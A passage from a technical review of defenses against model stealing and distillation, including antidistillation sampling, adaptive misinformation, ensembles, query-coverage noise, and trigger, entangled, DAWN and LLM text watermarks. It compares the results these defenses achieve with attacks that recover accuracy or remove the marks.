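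$$w(x,y) = \frac{e^{\eta v(x,y)}}{\sum_{(x',y') \in B} e^{\eta v(x',y')}},$$

where $\eta$ now sets how selective the attacker is. This is the provider's method in reverse. Antidistillation sampling makes harmful text more likely, and the attacker uses nearly the same calculation to find the text that still helps. The traces with low weights include some in which the teacher got stuck repeating a single word.

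Allouah and colleagues also tested a cheaper defense of their own, called Product-of-Experts. It blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy student:

$$P(t \mid c) \propto p_T(t \mid c)^{1-\mu}\; p_S(t \mid c)^{\mu}$$

This requires no gradients and makes the teacher less likely to generate text that only the teacher would generate. The table gives accuracies for both defenses on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

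| Problems | Defense | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, chosen weights | Time to write answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% | 1.00× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% | 1.64× |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 1.00× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% | 3.85× |
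| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% | 2.33× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling appeared to lower the student's accuracy by 23 points, but the attacker recovered about 18 of them just by reweighting. The remaining loss of about five points was no larger than the drop in accuracy of the provider's own model, the teacher, which also took almost three times as long to write each answer. The tradeoff was better for the provider on MATH, where the teacher lost less than a point, although those results varied more between runs.

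Allouah and colleagues didn't let their attacker send further queries, choose its questions or rewrite the traces. A real attacker could do all three, so they treat the recovered accuracy as a minimum.

### Right answers with damaged reasoning

The teacher's score is a poor measure of what customers lose, because it counts only final answers. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found that antidistillation sampling sometimes produced a correct answer after reasoning that was full of meaningless fragments or switched out of English partway through. They call this "anti-distillation hacking".

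*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) measured how noticeable the damage from antidistillation sampling is. On average, the traces contained about 600 repeated tokens, and around 59% of a trace had no meaningful content. The damage varied widely by task. At one setting ($\lambda = 0.08$), the teacher's accuracy on MATH fell only from 54.7% to 53.8%, and a language-model judge's rating of the traces fell only from 4.62 to 4.44. On GSM8K, the same setting cut accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6% and the rating from 4.89 to 3.04. A provider would therefore have to tune the defense for every kind of question its customers ask.

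Easily spotted damage also helps the attacker, who can discard the bad traces or query the teacher again. When Hartman and colleagues let an attacker query repeatedly and filter out repetition, the student clearly improved.

The choice of filter matters, however. Dao and colleagues filtered by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, and discarded the most surprising fifth of the traces. This hardly worked against antidistillation sampling, changing the student's accuracy by between −1.4 and +2.7 points at four strengths of the defense. It probably failed because a word repeated hundreds of times is very predictable. Hartman and colleagues measured lower perplexity for the altered GSM8K traces than for clean ones, so the altered traces would pass a perplexity filter but not one that detects repetition.

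Both groups proposed replacements that make the teacher's answers easier to read. Dao and colleagues train a small add-on to the teacher in advance, so no proxy has to run while the teacher generates answers. Generating a batch took 31.5 seconds with the add-on, 25.8 without a defense and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling. When the teacher scored 79% to 80% on GSM8K, a student trained on its answers scored 47.7% with the add-on and 50.8% with antidistillation sampling.

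That lead is small, and filtering can reverse it. At the strongest setting, the perplexity filter raised the student's accuracy under the new defense from 34.2% to 44.6%, above the 41.3% it reached under antidistillation sampling with the same filter. It is also unclear whether the new defense produced sounder reasoning. In a blind check of 50 traces from each method, 36 from the new defense and 31 from antidistillation sampling were strictly valid, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

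Hartman and colleagues delete sentences from the teacher's reasoning after it has finished answering. They pick sentences that strongly influence what comes later, starting with those in which the model expresses doubt, makes a plan or checks its work. Since the final answer already exists, the teacher's score can't fall. On GSM8K, the official accuracy stayed at 88.9%, while the judge's rating fell from 4.89 to 4.68 with up to five deletions, to 1.73 with up to 15, and to 1.06, near the bottom of the scale, with up to 30. By the 2022 definition, this defense would come close to "accuracy preserved".

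### What is left after reinforcement learning

Javaheri and colleagues trained student models on traces altered by antidistillation sampling, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. They used three strengths of sampling, which lowered the teacher's score by 10% (low), 30% (mild) and 86% (high). The table gives the students' average accuracy on three sets of math problems.

| Student | Traces it trained on | Before reinforcement learning | After |
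|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | None | 24.3% | 40.3% |
| | Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% |
| | Low setting | 34.9% | 40.8% |
| | Mild setting | 30.7% | 41.3% |
| | High setting | 13.1% | 34.3% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | None | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| | Unaltered | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| | Low setting | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| | Mild setting | 14.0% | 21.4% |

For the Qwen student, the low and mild settings lost all effect, and Javaheri and colleagues conclude that the defense can give a false sense of security. But the defense had almost no benefit to remove for this student, because reinforcement learning alone took it to 40.3% and adding unaltered traces brought only 0.3 points more.

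The Llama student is the more informative case, because unaltered traces still raised its final score by 3.6 points. Llama students trained on altered traces finished below the one trained without traces, so the attacker would have done better not to distill at all. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that these students may simply have learned from a worse teacher. That would make little difference to an attacker, but it matters to the provider, whose customers use the same worse model.

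Weaker settings, which would have reduced the accuracy of the provider's model less, made no noticeable difference to the Llama student even before reinforcement learning. This is less encouraging than the results of Savani and colleagues, whose defense lowered a student's accuracy by nine points while lowering the teacher's by one, though with different models and training. If the 10% loss is typical, a model that solved 80 of a customer's 100 problems would now solve 72, and Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any provider would accept that.

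## Adaptive misinformation: wrong answers only for suspicious queries

Prediction poisoning and antidistillation sampling make answers worse for every customer. A provider that could recognize an attacker's queries would need to worsen only the answers to those queries. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) applied this idea to image classifiers in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*. Their defense answers normally when a query resembles the training data and gives deliberately wrong answers to all other queries.

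### A confidence test, a second network and a switch

Kariyappa and Qureshi identify out-of-distribution queries using the model's confidence, $y_{\max} = \max_i y_i$, the highest probability in its answer. A query counts as in-distribution if $y_{\max}$ is above a threshold $\tau$. Classifiers can be confident about images unlike anything in their training data, so the provider also uses outlier exposure, which trains the model to give every class the same probability on a collection of unrelated images. For a classifier of flower species, the unrelated images were indoor scenes.

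Suspicious queries get their answers from a second network, $\hat f$, which the provider trains to be wrong. Ordinary training lowers $-\log f_y(x)$, where $f_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct class $y$. Training for the second network lowers

$$-\log\big(1 - \hat f_y(x)\big),$$

which is smallest when the correct class gets no probability at all. The service then returns a mix of the two outputs:

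$$y' = (1-\alpha)\, f(x) + \alpha\, \hat f(x), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{\nu (y_{\max} - \tau)}}.$$

The constant $\nu$ controls how sharply the service switches from one network to the other, and Kariyappa and Qureshi set it to 1,000. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the second network assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 2% for cat, 8% for dog and 90% for fox.

| Model's own answer (cat, dog, fox) | α | Answer returned |
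|---|---|---|
| 95%, 4%, 1% | Almost exactly 0 | 95%, 4%, 1% |
| 90.1%, 7%, 2.9% | 0.27 | 66.4%, 7.3%, 26.3% |
| 67%, 24%, 9% | Almost exactly 1 | 2%, 8%, 90% |

The switch is smooth only in theory. With $\nu$ at 1,000, $\alpha$ falls from 99% to 1% as the model's confidence rises by less than one percentage point, so nearly every query gets one network's answer or the other's. A higher threshold catches more attackers and misleads more honest users. (The paper's text has this the wrong way round, but it follows from the formula.)

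### How much it protected

Kariyappa and Qureshi report that their defense lowered copies' accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. A stronger setting lowered the flower classifier's accuracy for honest users by about seven points, from 98.2% to 91.1%. At that setting, a Knockoff Nets copy reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning.

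At strong settings, prediction poisoning could push the victim's accuracy down to 0% while copies of the digit and flower classifiers stayed near 50%, because the altered probabilities were still correlated with the true ones. The second network's answers reveal much less, and producing them takes less extra computation than running the model a second time. Against the Jacobian attack, adaptive misinformation had a small advantage over prediction poisoning when the attacker trained on labels alone.

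Chen and colleagues later got much weaker results on CIFAR-10. The defense lowered the victim's accuracy from 92.7% to 90.2% and that of a copy made with Knockoff Nets from 87.4% to 83.2%. The copy's accuracy rose to 86.9% when the attacker used a method from Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) to estimate the original probabilities. Honest users therefore lost about 2.5 points, while the best attacker lost half a point. Chen and colleagues were testing adaptive misinformation as a rival to their own defense and chose the rival's threshold themselves, so these results may understate how well it can work.

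### An ensemble that disagrees about unfamiliar images

Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2021), in *Protecting DNNs from Theft Using an Ensemble of Diverse Models*, did away with the confidence test. They train five models to agree on the correct answer for in-distribution images and to disagree about everything else. To make them disagree, they add a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$\log \sum_{a<b} \exp\big(\cos(\tilde y_a, \tilde y_b)\big)$$

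Here $\tilde y_a$ and $\tilde y_b$ are two models' probability vectors for the same unrelated image, and the cosine is large when the vectors point the same way. A secret rule picks one model to answer each query. An attacker who sends unrelated images gets inconsistent answers because the models disagree on them, and a copy trained on those answers learns little of use. An honest customer gets nearly the same answer whichever model replies, and accuracy fell by at most half a point on the five tasks tested.

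The secret rule is a small network trained on an unrelated task, such as recognizing house numbers. Its output rarely changes when an image is slightly rotated or recolored, so an attacker can't easily get a second model's answer for the same image. They can still try by sending five heavily altered versions of each image and averaging the answers. The table gives the accuracy of copies made with Knockoff Nets, with adaptive misinformation set to reduce accuracy for honest users about as much as the ensemble does.

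| Victim's task | No defense | Adaptive misinformation | Ensemble | Ensemble, attacker averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.2% | 83.5% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
| Clothing | 34.8% | 27.5% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 77.2% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 51.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Flowers | 69.9% | 27.2% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

The ensemble beat adaptive misinformation on every task except flowers. Averaging undid much of the ensemble's advantage on three of the five tasks, leaving only two points of protection on CIFAR-100, but it didn't help the attacker at all on clothing and CIFAR-10. Averaging also required five times as many queries.

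### The argument behind the defense

The ensemble needs attackers to send unfamiliar images. Adaptive misinformation needs that and more, because it depends on three premises:

1. Attackers mostly send out-of-distribution queries.
2. Honest users rarely do.
3. The model's confidence can tell the two kinds of query apart.

If all three are true, wrong answers harm attackers and almost nobody else.

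### Attackers who have the right data

The premise about attackers was true of the attacks that Kariyappa and Qureshi studied, whose designers assumed that good data was scarce. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) instead gave the attacker a random share of the victim's training inputs and let it query the victim only with those. The victims were a CIFAR-10 classifier and a language classifier for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

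| Share of training inputs | Copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| Victim's own accuracy | 95.5% | 83.6% |

They then trained copies on the same inputs, some with the victim's top labels and others with the correct labels from the original dataset. All three kinds of copy were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. The attacker gained nothing from the victim beyond the labels, which is why Shafran and colleagues call the victim a "labeling oracle". Confidence tests don't help much here, for the same reason that VarDetect doesn't.

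Unfamiliar images mattered only to attackers with very little data. Adding them improved a copy of a CIFAR-10 model by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the training set, and by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of it.

These results make the defense look weaker and the theft less profitable. Shafran and colleagues estimate that labeling all of CIFAR-10 commercially costs $2,000 to $2,400. At the higher price, an attacker with 3,000 suitable images saves money if each query costs less than 80 cents. A data-free attacker who needs 20 million queries saves money only if each costs less than about a hundredth of a cent. Someone who already has the images might therefore do just as well to hire people to label them.

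That isn't true of every task. Labels for medical scans require specialists, so a rival with its own unlabeled scans may find it cheaper to get labels from the victim model. Jagielski and colleagues consider this the natural case, because a thief who wants a model for its own use presumably has data it wants labeled. Shafran and colleagues drew the attacker's data from the victim's own training set, whereas a rival's scans would differ somewhat from the victim's, so their figures somewhat overstate how well the rival would do. Still, a direct competitor seems to be as much of a problem for adaptive misinformation as for services that return only labels.

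### What confidence can and can't detect

Shafran and colleagues also built something close to adaptive misinformation, though they meant it to measure how much attackers learn from unfamiliar inputs, not to be a product. It gives plausible false answers to any query with confidence below a threshold.

Raw confidence was a poor test. The CIFAR-10 classifier was more than 90% confident about 59% of images made of random pixels. Outlier exposure, which this model hadn't had, would probably have lowered that figure. Shafran and colleagues divided the logits by 2 before the softmax, which makes every answer less confident. The photograph with logits of 3, 2 and 1 goes from 67% cat to 51%. Almost no random images then passed, but many real ones failed too. The table gives the share of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images that the test wrongly flagged, and the resulting accuracy for honest users.

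| Threshold | Flagged, normal logits | Accuracy | Flagged, halved logits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 94.5% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 93.2% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 6.5% | 92.0% | 40.5% | 60.4% |
| 99% | 10.6% | 88.9% | 99.7% | 2.3% |

At a threshold of 90%, the provider can either let most noise through or give false answers to about one in six honest queries. Better detectors would improve on this, and detecting an attacker's photographs is a different problem from detecting noise, but the table shows how quickly false answers to honest queries increase as the test becomes stricter.

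The test did even worse on text. The MNLI model was often highly confident about sentences from Wikipedia, and even about strings of real words in random order, probably because both share many common words with real queries. Random strings of letters were easier to tell apart from real queries.

Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that an attacker could adapt by keeping only the confident answers, assuming they came from the real model. They suggest making the second network's answers more confident, or the real model's less so, until the two look alike. They expect the attacker to need many more queries in any case, since the real model answers few of them.

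### Honest users with unusual inputs

In the same table, with normal logits and a threshold of 90%, the test flagged 4.7% of images from honest users, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The model must therefore have classified roughly half or more of the flagged images correctly. These were hard cases, and the defense replaced the model's correct answers with false ones.

Real customers would probably get less accurate answers than this test suggests, because the test images came from the same collection as the training images. A hospital might buy a new scanner or treat a patient with a rare disease, and the model's confidence would be lower on those scans. An undefended model might well be wrong on them too, but the doctor could see the low confidence and know not to rely on the answer. With the defense, the answer comes from a network trained to avoid the right one. If the provider has also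 made that network report high confidence to fool attackers, the doctor gets no warning.

Refusing to answer suspicious queries would be much safer for a patient than giving wrong answers. But it would also tell an attacker exactly which queries to discard, so the provider would lose most of the benefit of misinformation. Deliberately wrong answers may be acceptable in a photo-sorting service, but they seem hard to justify in a medical one, however small the average loss of accuracy.

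### Judging users by how much they cover

Adaptive misinformation is stateless, but Kariyappa and Qureshi also suggested blocking users who send a large share of unfamiliar queries, which would require a record of each user. Two later active defenses are designed to keep such records and measure how much of the model a series of queries has explored.

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, protect encoders, the self-supervised models that return a long list of numbers for each image. An honest customer usually has one task, such as reading house numbers, and its images occupy a small part of the space of possible outputs. Someone copying the whole encoder has to explore much more of it. B4B divides the space into 4,096 buckets, so that similar outputs fall into the same one, and tracks the fraction $E$ that each user has filled. It then adds random noise with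 standard deviation

$$\sigma = \lambda\left(e^{\ln(a/\lambda)\, E/b} - 1\right).$$

In the main experiments, $\lambda$ is one millionth, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.8, so the noise reaches 1 when a user has filled 80% of the buckets. The test customers filled less than 30% of the buckets with 50,000 queries, and even at 30% the noise is only about 0.0002. It rises to 0.18 at 70%. At about 76% it reaches 0.5, which is enough to make a customer's classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

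With B4B, honest users lost less than one point of accuracy on all four tasks. An attacker who sent 50,000 general photographs got a copy that supported 35.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, down from 65.2% without the defense. With 100,000 photographs, accuracy fell to 12.0% because the later answers were so noisy. B4B also scrambles each account's outputs differently, so an attacker can't simply pool several accounts.

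B4B doesn't require a customer's images to look like the training data, so the hospital with a new scanner would probably be fine. A customer with broad needs, such as a company indexing a varied photo library, is at risk because its queries could cover as much of the embedding space as an attacker's.

QUEEN, the defense by Chen and colleagues, nearly reverses the logic of adaptive misinformation by treating the most typical images as the most valuable to a thief. For each class, it tracks a circle around the average training image in a simplified map of the model's features. Queries inside the circle get exact answers until the running total passes the threshold, and then the provider tries to reverse the copy's training. Queries outside the circle always get blurred probabilities but keep their label, which harms honest users with unusual inputs less than a false answer would.

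The reversal is simple to work out. If the copy currently predicts $h$ and the true answer is $y$, training pushes its raw scores by $y - h$. To push them the opposite way, the provider returns

$$\tilde y = 2h - y.$$

Suppose the copy predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for cat, dog and fox, and the true answer is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The provider returns (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which lowers the copy's score for "cat" by as much as the true answer would have raised it. The provider has to estimate $h$ with stand-in models. If the calculated answer includes a negative probability, the provider returns the valid vector closest in direction.

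On CIFAR-10, a Knockoff Nets attacker who didn't account for QUEEN got a copy with 10.0% accuracy, no better than guessing. An attacker who trained on labels alone still reached 81.2%, and one who estimated the original probabilities reached 84.2%. Returning only labels to everyone held the best attacker in the same tests to 85.2% without reducing the victim's accuracy. QUEEN held the best attacker one point lower, but reduced accuracy for honest users by 2.7 points.

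### Sending suspicious queries out early

A defense can also treat suspicious queries differently without keeping records. *Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attaches small classifiers to several intermediate layers of a network. A query passes through the layers and leaves at the first classifier whose confidence reaches a set threshold. Training gives the early classifiers low confidence on in-distribution images and high confidence on unfamiliar ones. In-distribution images therefore tend to go deeper, while an attacker's queries tend to leave early, with answers based on features that carry little information about the image's content.

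In one test, 55% of an attacker's queries exited the network at the first exit, while more than half of legitimate queries exited at the third. The network also used less computation and ran about twice as fast as an undefended one. Answers from early exits presumably arrive sooner, which might help an attacker work out which ones to discard.

The defense lowered the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 94.9% to 94.3%. A data-free attacker who saw full probabilities got a copy with 53.9% accuracy instead of 87.4%. When the attacker saw only labels, the copy's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 76.5%. On a 200-species bird classifier queried with general photographs, the labels-only copy's accuracy fell from 31.3% to 16.0%, so the protection doesn't depend entirely on altering the probabilities.

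Luan and colleagues criticize detectors that look for out-of-distribution queries because attackers can change what they send, but their own training depends on the same distinction. The attacker they tested with in-distribution data used the Jacobian attack, which starts from a small set of real images and then alters them. A competitor with thousands of unaltered images would be a harder test, since its queries should go as deep into the network as any customer's.

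## Reactive defenses: watermarks that a copy inherits

A competitor with thousands of suitable images can copy a model despite most defenses that act while queries come in. A watermark can help the owner prove the theft later, though it doesn't prevent it. The owner plants some secret behavior in the model, such as an absurd answer to a particular image, and looks for the same behavior in a suspect model. An independently trained model is unlikely to share it. Getting the behavior into a copy is difficult because the attacker chooses the queries and does the training.

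### Trigger images learned in training

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) watermarks classifiers by training them on 100 abstract trigger images, each with a random label such as "automobile", along with the ordinary training data. Large networks have enough spare capacity to memorize a hundred exceptions. The marked CIFAR-10 classifier gave the assigned label for all 100 triggers, while an unmarked one did so for seven. The watermark did not reduce accuracy on ordinary test images, which was 93.8% for the marked model and 93.4% for the unmarked one.

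The mark was hard to remove from the network itself. Adi and colleagues continued training marked networks for as long as the original training had taken, and the mark mostly survived if the triggers had been in the training data from the start. After retraining on a different collection of photographs, the CIFAR-10 model still matched 72 of the 100 triggers. However, *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) showed that attackers who adapt to a scheme can generate their own trigger images for several kinds of scheme, then use those images to train the mark away.

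All these tests involve a thief who has the network's file, such as a customer who buys a model and resells it. In model extraction, the attacker trains a new network and doesn't know the triggers, so they never send them. Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, use a tiny model to show what happens then. It receives two numbers between 0 and 1 and should answer "yes" if they add up to more than 1. The owner plants an exception, so that the answer is also "yes" whenever $x_2$ is −1. The model computes

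$$s = R(x_1) + 2R(x_2) - R(x_2 + 2) + 1, \qquad R(z) = \max(0, z),$$

and answers "yes" if $s$ is positive. For ordinary inputs this equals $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is correct. If $x_2$ is −1, it equals $x_1$, so the answer is "yes" as planned. An attacker who queries the model with ordinary inputs gets a copy that computes

$$s' = 0.96\,R(x_1) + 1.08\,R(x_2) - 1.$$

The two models agree on nearly every ordinary input. But if $x_2$ is −1, the copy's score is at most −0.04, so it outputs "no". The copy lacks the mark even though the attacker, who had no reason to send −1, did nothing to remove it.

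### Entangled watermarks

Jia and colleagues found a similar separation in a small digit classifier, which used different neurons for trigger images than for ordinary digits. Ordinary queries reveal little about neurons they don't activate. With an entangled watermark, the owner trains the model to use the same neurons for both kinds of image. For example, the owner might add a small square to pictures of the digit 1, label them "9", and train the model to represent them much as it represents real 9s.

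To measure how well the two groups mix, Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbor loss:

$$S = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\sum_{j \ne i,\ g_j = g_i} e^{-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / T}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-\lVert h_i - h_k\rVert^2 / T}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the network's internal features for image $i$, $g_i$ is its group (trigger or real 9), and $T$ controls how quickly distant images stop counting. The fraction is the share of an image's close neighbors that belong to its own group. If the groups form separate clusters, the fraction is near 1 and $S$ is near 0. If two equal groups mix completely, the fraction is about one half and $S$ is about 0.69. The owner then trains the model to minimize

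$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \kappa \sum_{l} S_l,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $S_l$ is the mixing in layer $l$. The minus sign rewards mixing, and $\kappa$ sets how much it counts against accuracy.

In the tests, the attacker queried the victim model with the inputs that model was trained on, then trained a copy on the answers. The table compares entangled watermarks with ordinary triggers. The last two columns give the share of triggers that still worked in the copy, minus the share that an unmarked model would match.

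| Victim's task | Victim's accuracy, ordinary triggers | Victim's accuracy, entangled | Ordinary triggers left in copy | Entangled triggers left in copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.0% | 98.9% | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing | 90.5% | 90.3% | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Clothing, deeper network | 91.6% | 88.3% | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| Spoken words | 98.1% | 97.5% | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.8% | 85.4% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
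| CIFAR-100 | 54.1% | 53.9% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

Entangling raised the average share of surviving triggers from 5.8% to 38.4% and lowered the victim's accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The deeper clothing network lost 3.3 points. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the tradeoff gets worse with deeper networks and harder tasks. This is a serious limitation because those models are the most worth stealing.

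An attacker who knows the method can try to reverse it by training the copy to keep the two groups apart. The attacker must guess which class the triggers come from and which label they get, and with ten classes there are 90 combinations. On clothing images, a wrong guess reduced the surviving triggers from 49% to 23%, and a correct guess reduced them to 6%. Alternatively, the attacker can give random answers to any query that looks like a trigger. One detector caught 99.9% of the triggers, but it also flagged enough ordinary images to lower the copy's accuracy by seven points.

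### DAWN: triggers from the attacker's own queries

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem of triggers that attackers never send. The service deliberately gives wrong labels for a small share of each client's queries. If the client trains a copy on the answers, those queries become the copy's triggers.

To decide which queries get a wrong label, the service combines each query $x$ with a secret key $K$ and computes a hash, a number that looks random to anyone without the key. Scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the hash leads to a wrong label if

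$$\text{hash}(K, x) < r,$$

where $r$ is the share of queries to mark. Another part of the hash determines how the service shuffles the highest probabilities, which gives the wrong label. The same image always gets the same answer, whoever sends it, so asking again doesn't expose the error.

An attacker might still send slightly altered versions of an image and discard the image if the labels differ. Szyller and colleagues therefore propose computing the hash from a coarse summary of the model's internal features, which small alterations rarely change. In a test on digits, more than 85% of the marked images would have stayed in the attacker's training set when the alterations were small.

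Across six victim models, the share of wrong answers needed for the watermark ranged from 0.03% to 0.43%. Every copy made by an extraction attack on these models repeated at least two-thirds of the planted labels. But the service doesn't try to distinguish attackers from customers, so an honest customer who sends 10,000 images to the digit classifier would get about 43 deliberately wrong labels and couldn't tell which they were.

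Attackers can remove the watermark by copying their own copy. They query the first copy with fresh images and train a second one on its answers, which include no deliberate errors. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the share of planted labels that the copy reproduced from 100% to 12%, while accuracy fell from 88.4% to 84.9%. On traffic signs, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The second round used another 100,000 general photographs but no further queries to the victim model.

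Attackers who had only a few real images and had to generate the rest lost much more accuracy. Their second copy of the digit classifier was 49% accurate, down from 71% for the first. Szyller and colleagues argue that DAWN still works where data is scarce, as in medical imaging. That holds against an outsider, but a rival medical company with its own scans could probably remove the mark with little loss of accuracy.

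### What forty matches prove

Suppose an owner has 100 triggers for a ten-class model. If an innocent model gives each planted label with a probability of one in ten, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. The chance of at least $k$ matches among $n$ triggers with $m$ classes is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{i} \left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{n-i}.$$

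A model trained independently would match about 10 triggers, give or take 3. It would match 20 or more in about one case in 500, and 40 or more in about three cases in $10^{15}$. A copy can therefore get most of the planted labels wrong and still be easy to recognize.

The risk of a false match also grows with the number of watermarks. With DAWN, each client's queries produce a different set of triggers, and the owner may have to check a suspect model against all of them. With a million clients, about 2,000 sets would reach 20 matches by chance, so 20 matches would not be evidence of copying. Forty would still be convincing, since the chance of any set reaching 40 would be about three in a billion. Szyller and colleagues require at least half the labels to match, and calculate that about 109 triggers per client keep the chance of a false accusation below one in $2^{64}$, even with a million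 clients.

Jia and colleagues aim for 95% confidence, which they reached with fewer than 100 test queries to their copies. At that level, the test would wrongly flag one innocent model in 20 as a copy. An owner who checks many competitors would need a stricter threshold and more triggers.

The calculation is valid only if innocent models match one trigger in ten. They may match more often if the planted label is plausible. For example, Jia and colleagues note that a horizontal line near the top of a 1 can make it look like a 7, so an unmarked model might also output "7". If innocent models matched 30% of the triggers, they would reach 40 matches about 2% of the time. Plausible labels could be a problem for DAWN, because it creates wrong labels by shuffling the model's most likely classes, and another model may well rank the same classes highly.

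The formula also treats the triggers as independent. That is reasonable for 100 unrelated abstract images with random labels, but less so for 100 pictures of a 1 with the same square, because a model that classifies one of them as a 9 will probably do the same with many others. The owner can check both conditions by running the triggers through several models known not to be copies.

The owner must also have chosen the triggers before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise anyone could compare two models, collect inputs on which their outputs differ, and claim one model's outputs as a watermark, which that model would then match perfectly. To prevent this, Szyller and colleagues have owners publish hashes of their model and its watermarks on a time-stamped public record. The hashes don't reveal the model or the watermarks, but a trusted judge can later check that the files match them. If both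 sides have registered a model, the one registered first counts as the original.

A thief might also plant a second watermark in a stolen model and claim to be its owner. Adi and colleagues tried this with 100 new triggers. When they retrained the model, it lost many of the new triggers but kept the original ones. Jia and colleagues got a similar result by pruning fewer than 10% of a copy's neurons and retraining the copy on the victim model's outputs. In both tests, the true owner could show which watermark was added later.

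### Word choices that pass into a student

For a language model, the provider can plant a slight bias in word choice instead of a wrong label. In a scheme called KGW, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model picks each token, and the service raises the scores of the green tokens a little. The lists depend on the previous $n-1$ tokens. With $n = 1$ they never change, and with $n = 2$ they depend on the token just before. If a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary is green and a text of $T$ tokens contains $G$ green ones, the detector computes

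$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)T}}.$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 52% of the tokens in a text are green. For 1,000 tokens, $z$ is 1.3, which is common by chance, but for 100,000 tokens it is 12.6, which practically never is. An owner can therefore detect even a faint bias by collecting enough text from a suspect model.

A student trained on watermarked text learns to predict the teacher's choices, including the bias the watermark adds. Researchers call a watermark that the student inherits this way radioactive. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested KGW and SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark used in the Gemini chatbot. SynthID-Text picks each token through a tournament between candidates with secret scores. They trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 200,000 questions and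 answers from a watermarked teacher, then examined a million tokens the student wrote in response to unrelated prompts.

Both marks were unmistakable when $n$ was 1 or 2. Only KGW's was detectable when $n$ was 3, and neither was when $n$ was 4. Longer patterns require many more rules, and each rule appears too rarely in the student's training data for the student to learn it. A provider that wants to trace students must therefore use short patterns.

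*TextSeal* (2026) reports that three text watermarks passed into students trained on reasoning traces. The students improved by 10% to 15% on grade-school math, and the marks did not significantly change that gain. This suggests that the marks did little harm to the text, for honest readers as well as for distillers. The researchers detected the marks by feeding the training traces back into the student and recording its top choice for each next token. This is easiest with an open model, which anyone can download and run.

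*Watermark Basins* (2026) notes that the inherited bias is specific to the provider's secret key, so it can point to a particular teacher, but not necessarily to a customer. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), a text watermark can carry a short message such as an account identifier, but the published version of SynthID-Text doesn't. A DAWN watermark does identify the client whose queries trained the copy. Students with several watermarked teachers are even harder to trace, because Pan and colleagues found that the marks can collide.

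### Paraphrasing, neutralization and further training

Pan and colleagues tried three ways of removing the marks. The first was to paraphrase the teacher's text before training. For the other two, the attacker first worked out the watermark's rules by comparing the student before and after training to see which tokens had become more likely in each context. The attacker could then paraphrase the text while avoiding those tokens, or train on the marked text unchanged and lower those tokens' scores whenever the student generated text, which the researchers call neutralization.

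The table gives p-values, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high. A very small p-value is strong evidence of the watermark.

| Watermark | Tokens tested | No removal | Plain paraphrasing | Targeted paraphrasing | Neutralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW, $n=1$ | 3,000 | $3 \times 10^{-81}$ | 0.00001 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| KGW, $n=2$ | 30,000 | $8 \times 10^{-79}$ | 0.0000001 | 0.74 | 0.012 |
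| KGW, $n=3$ | 1 million | $2 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
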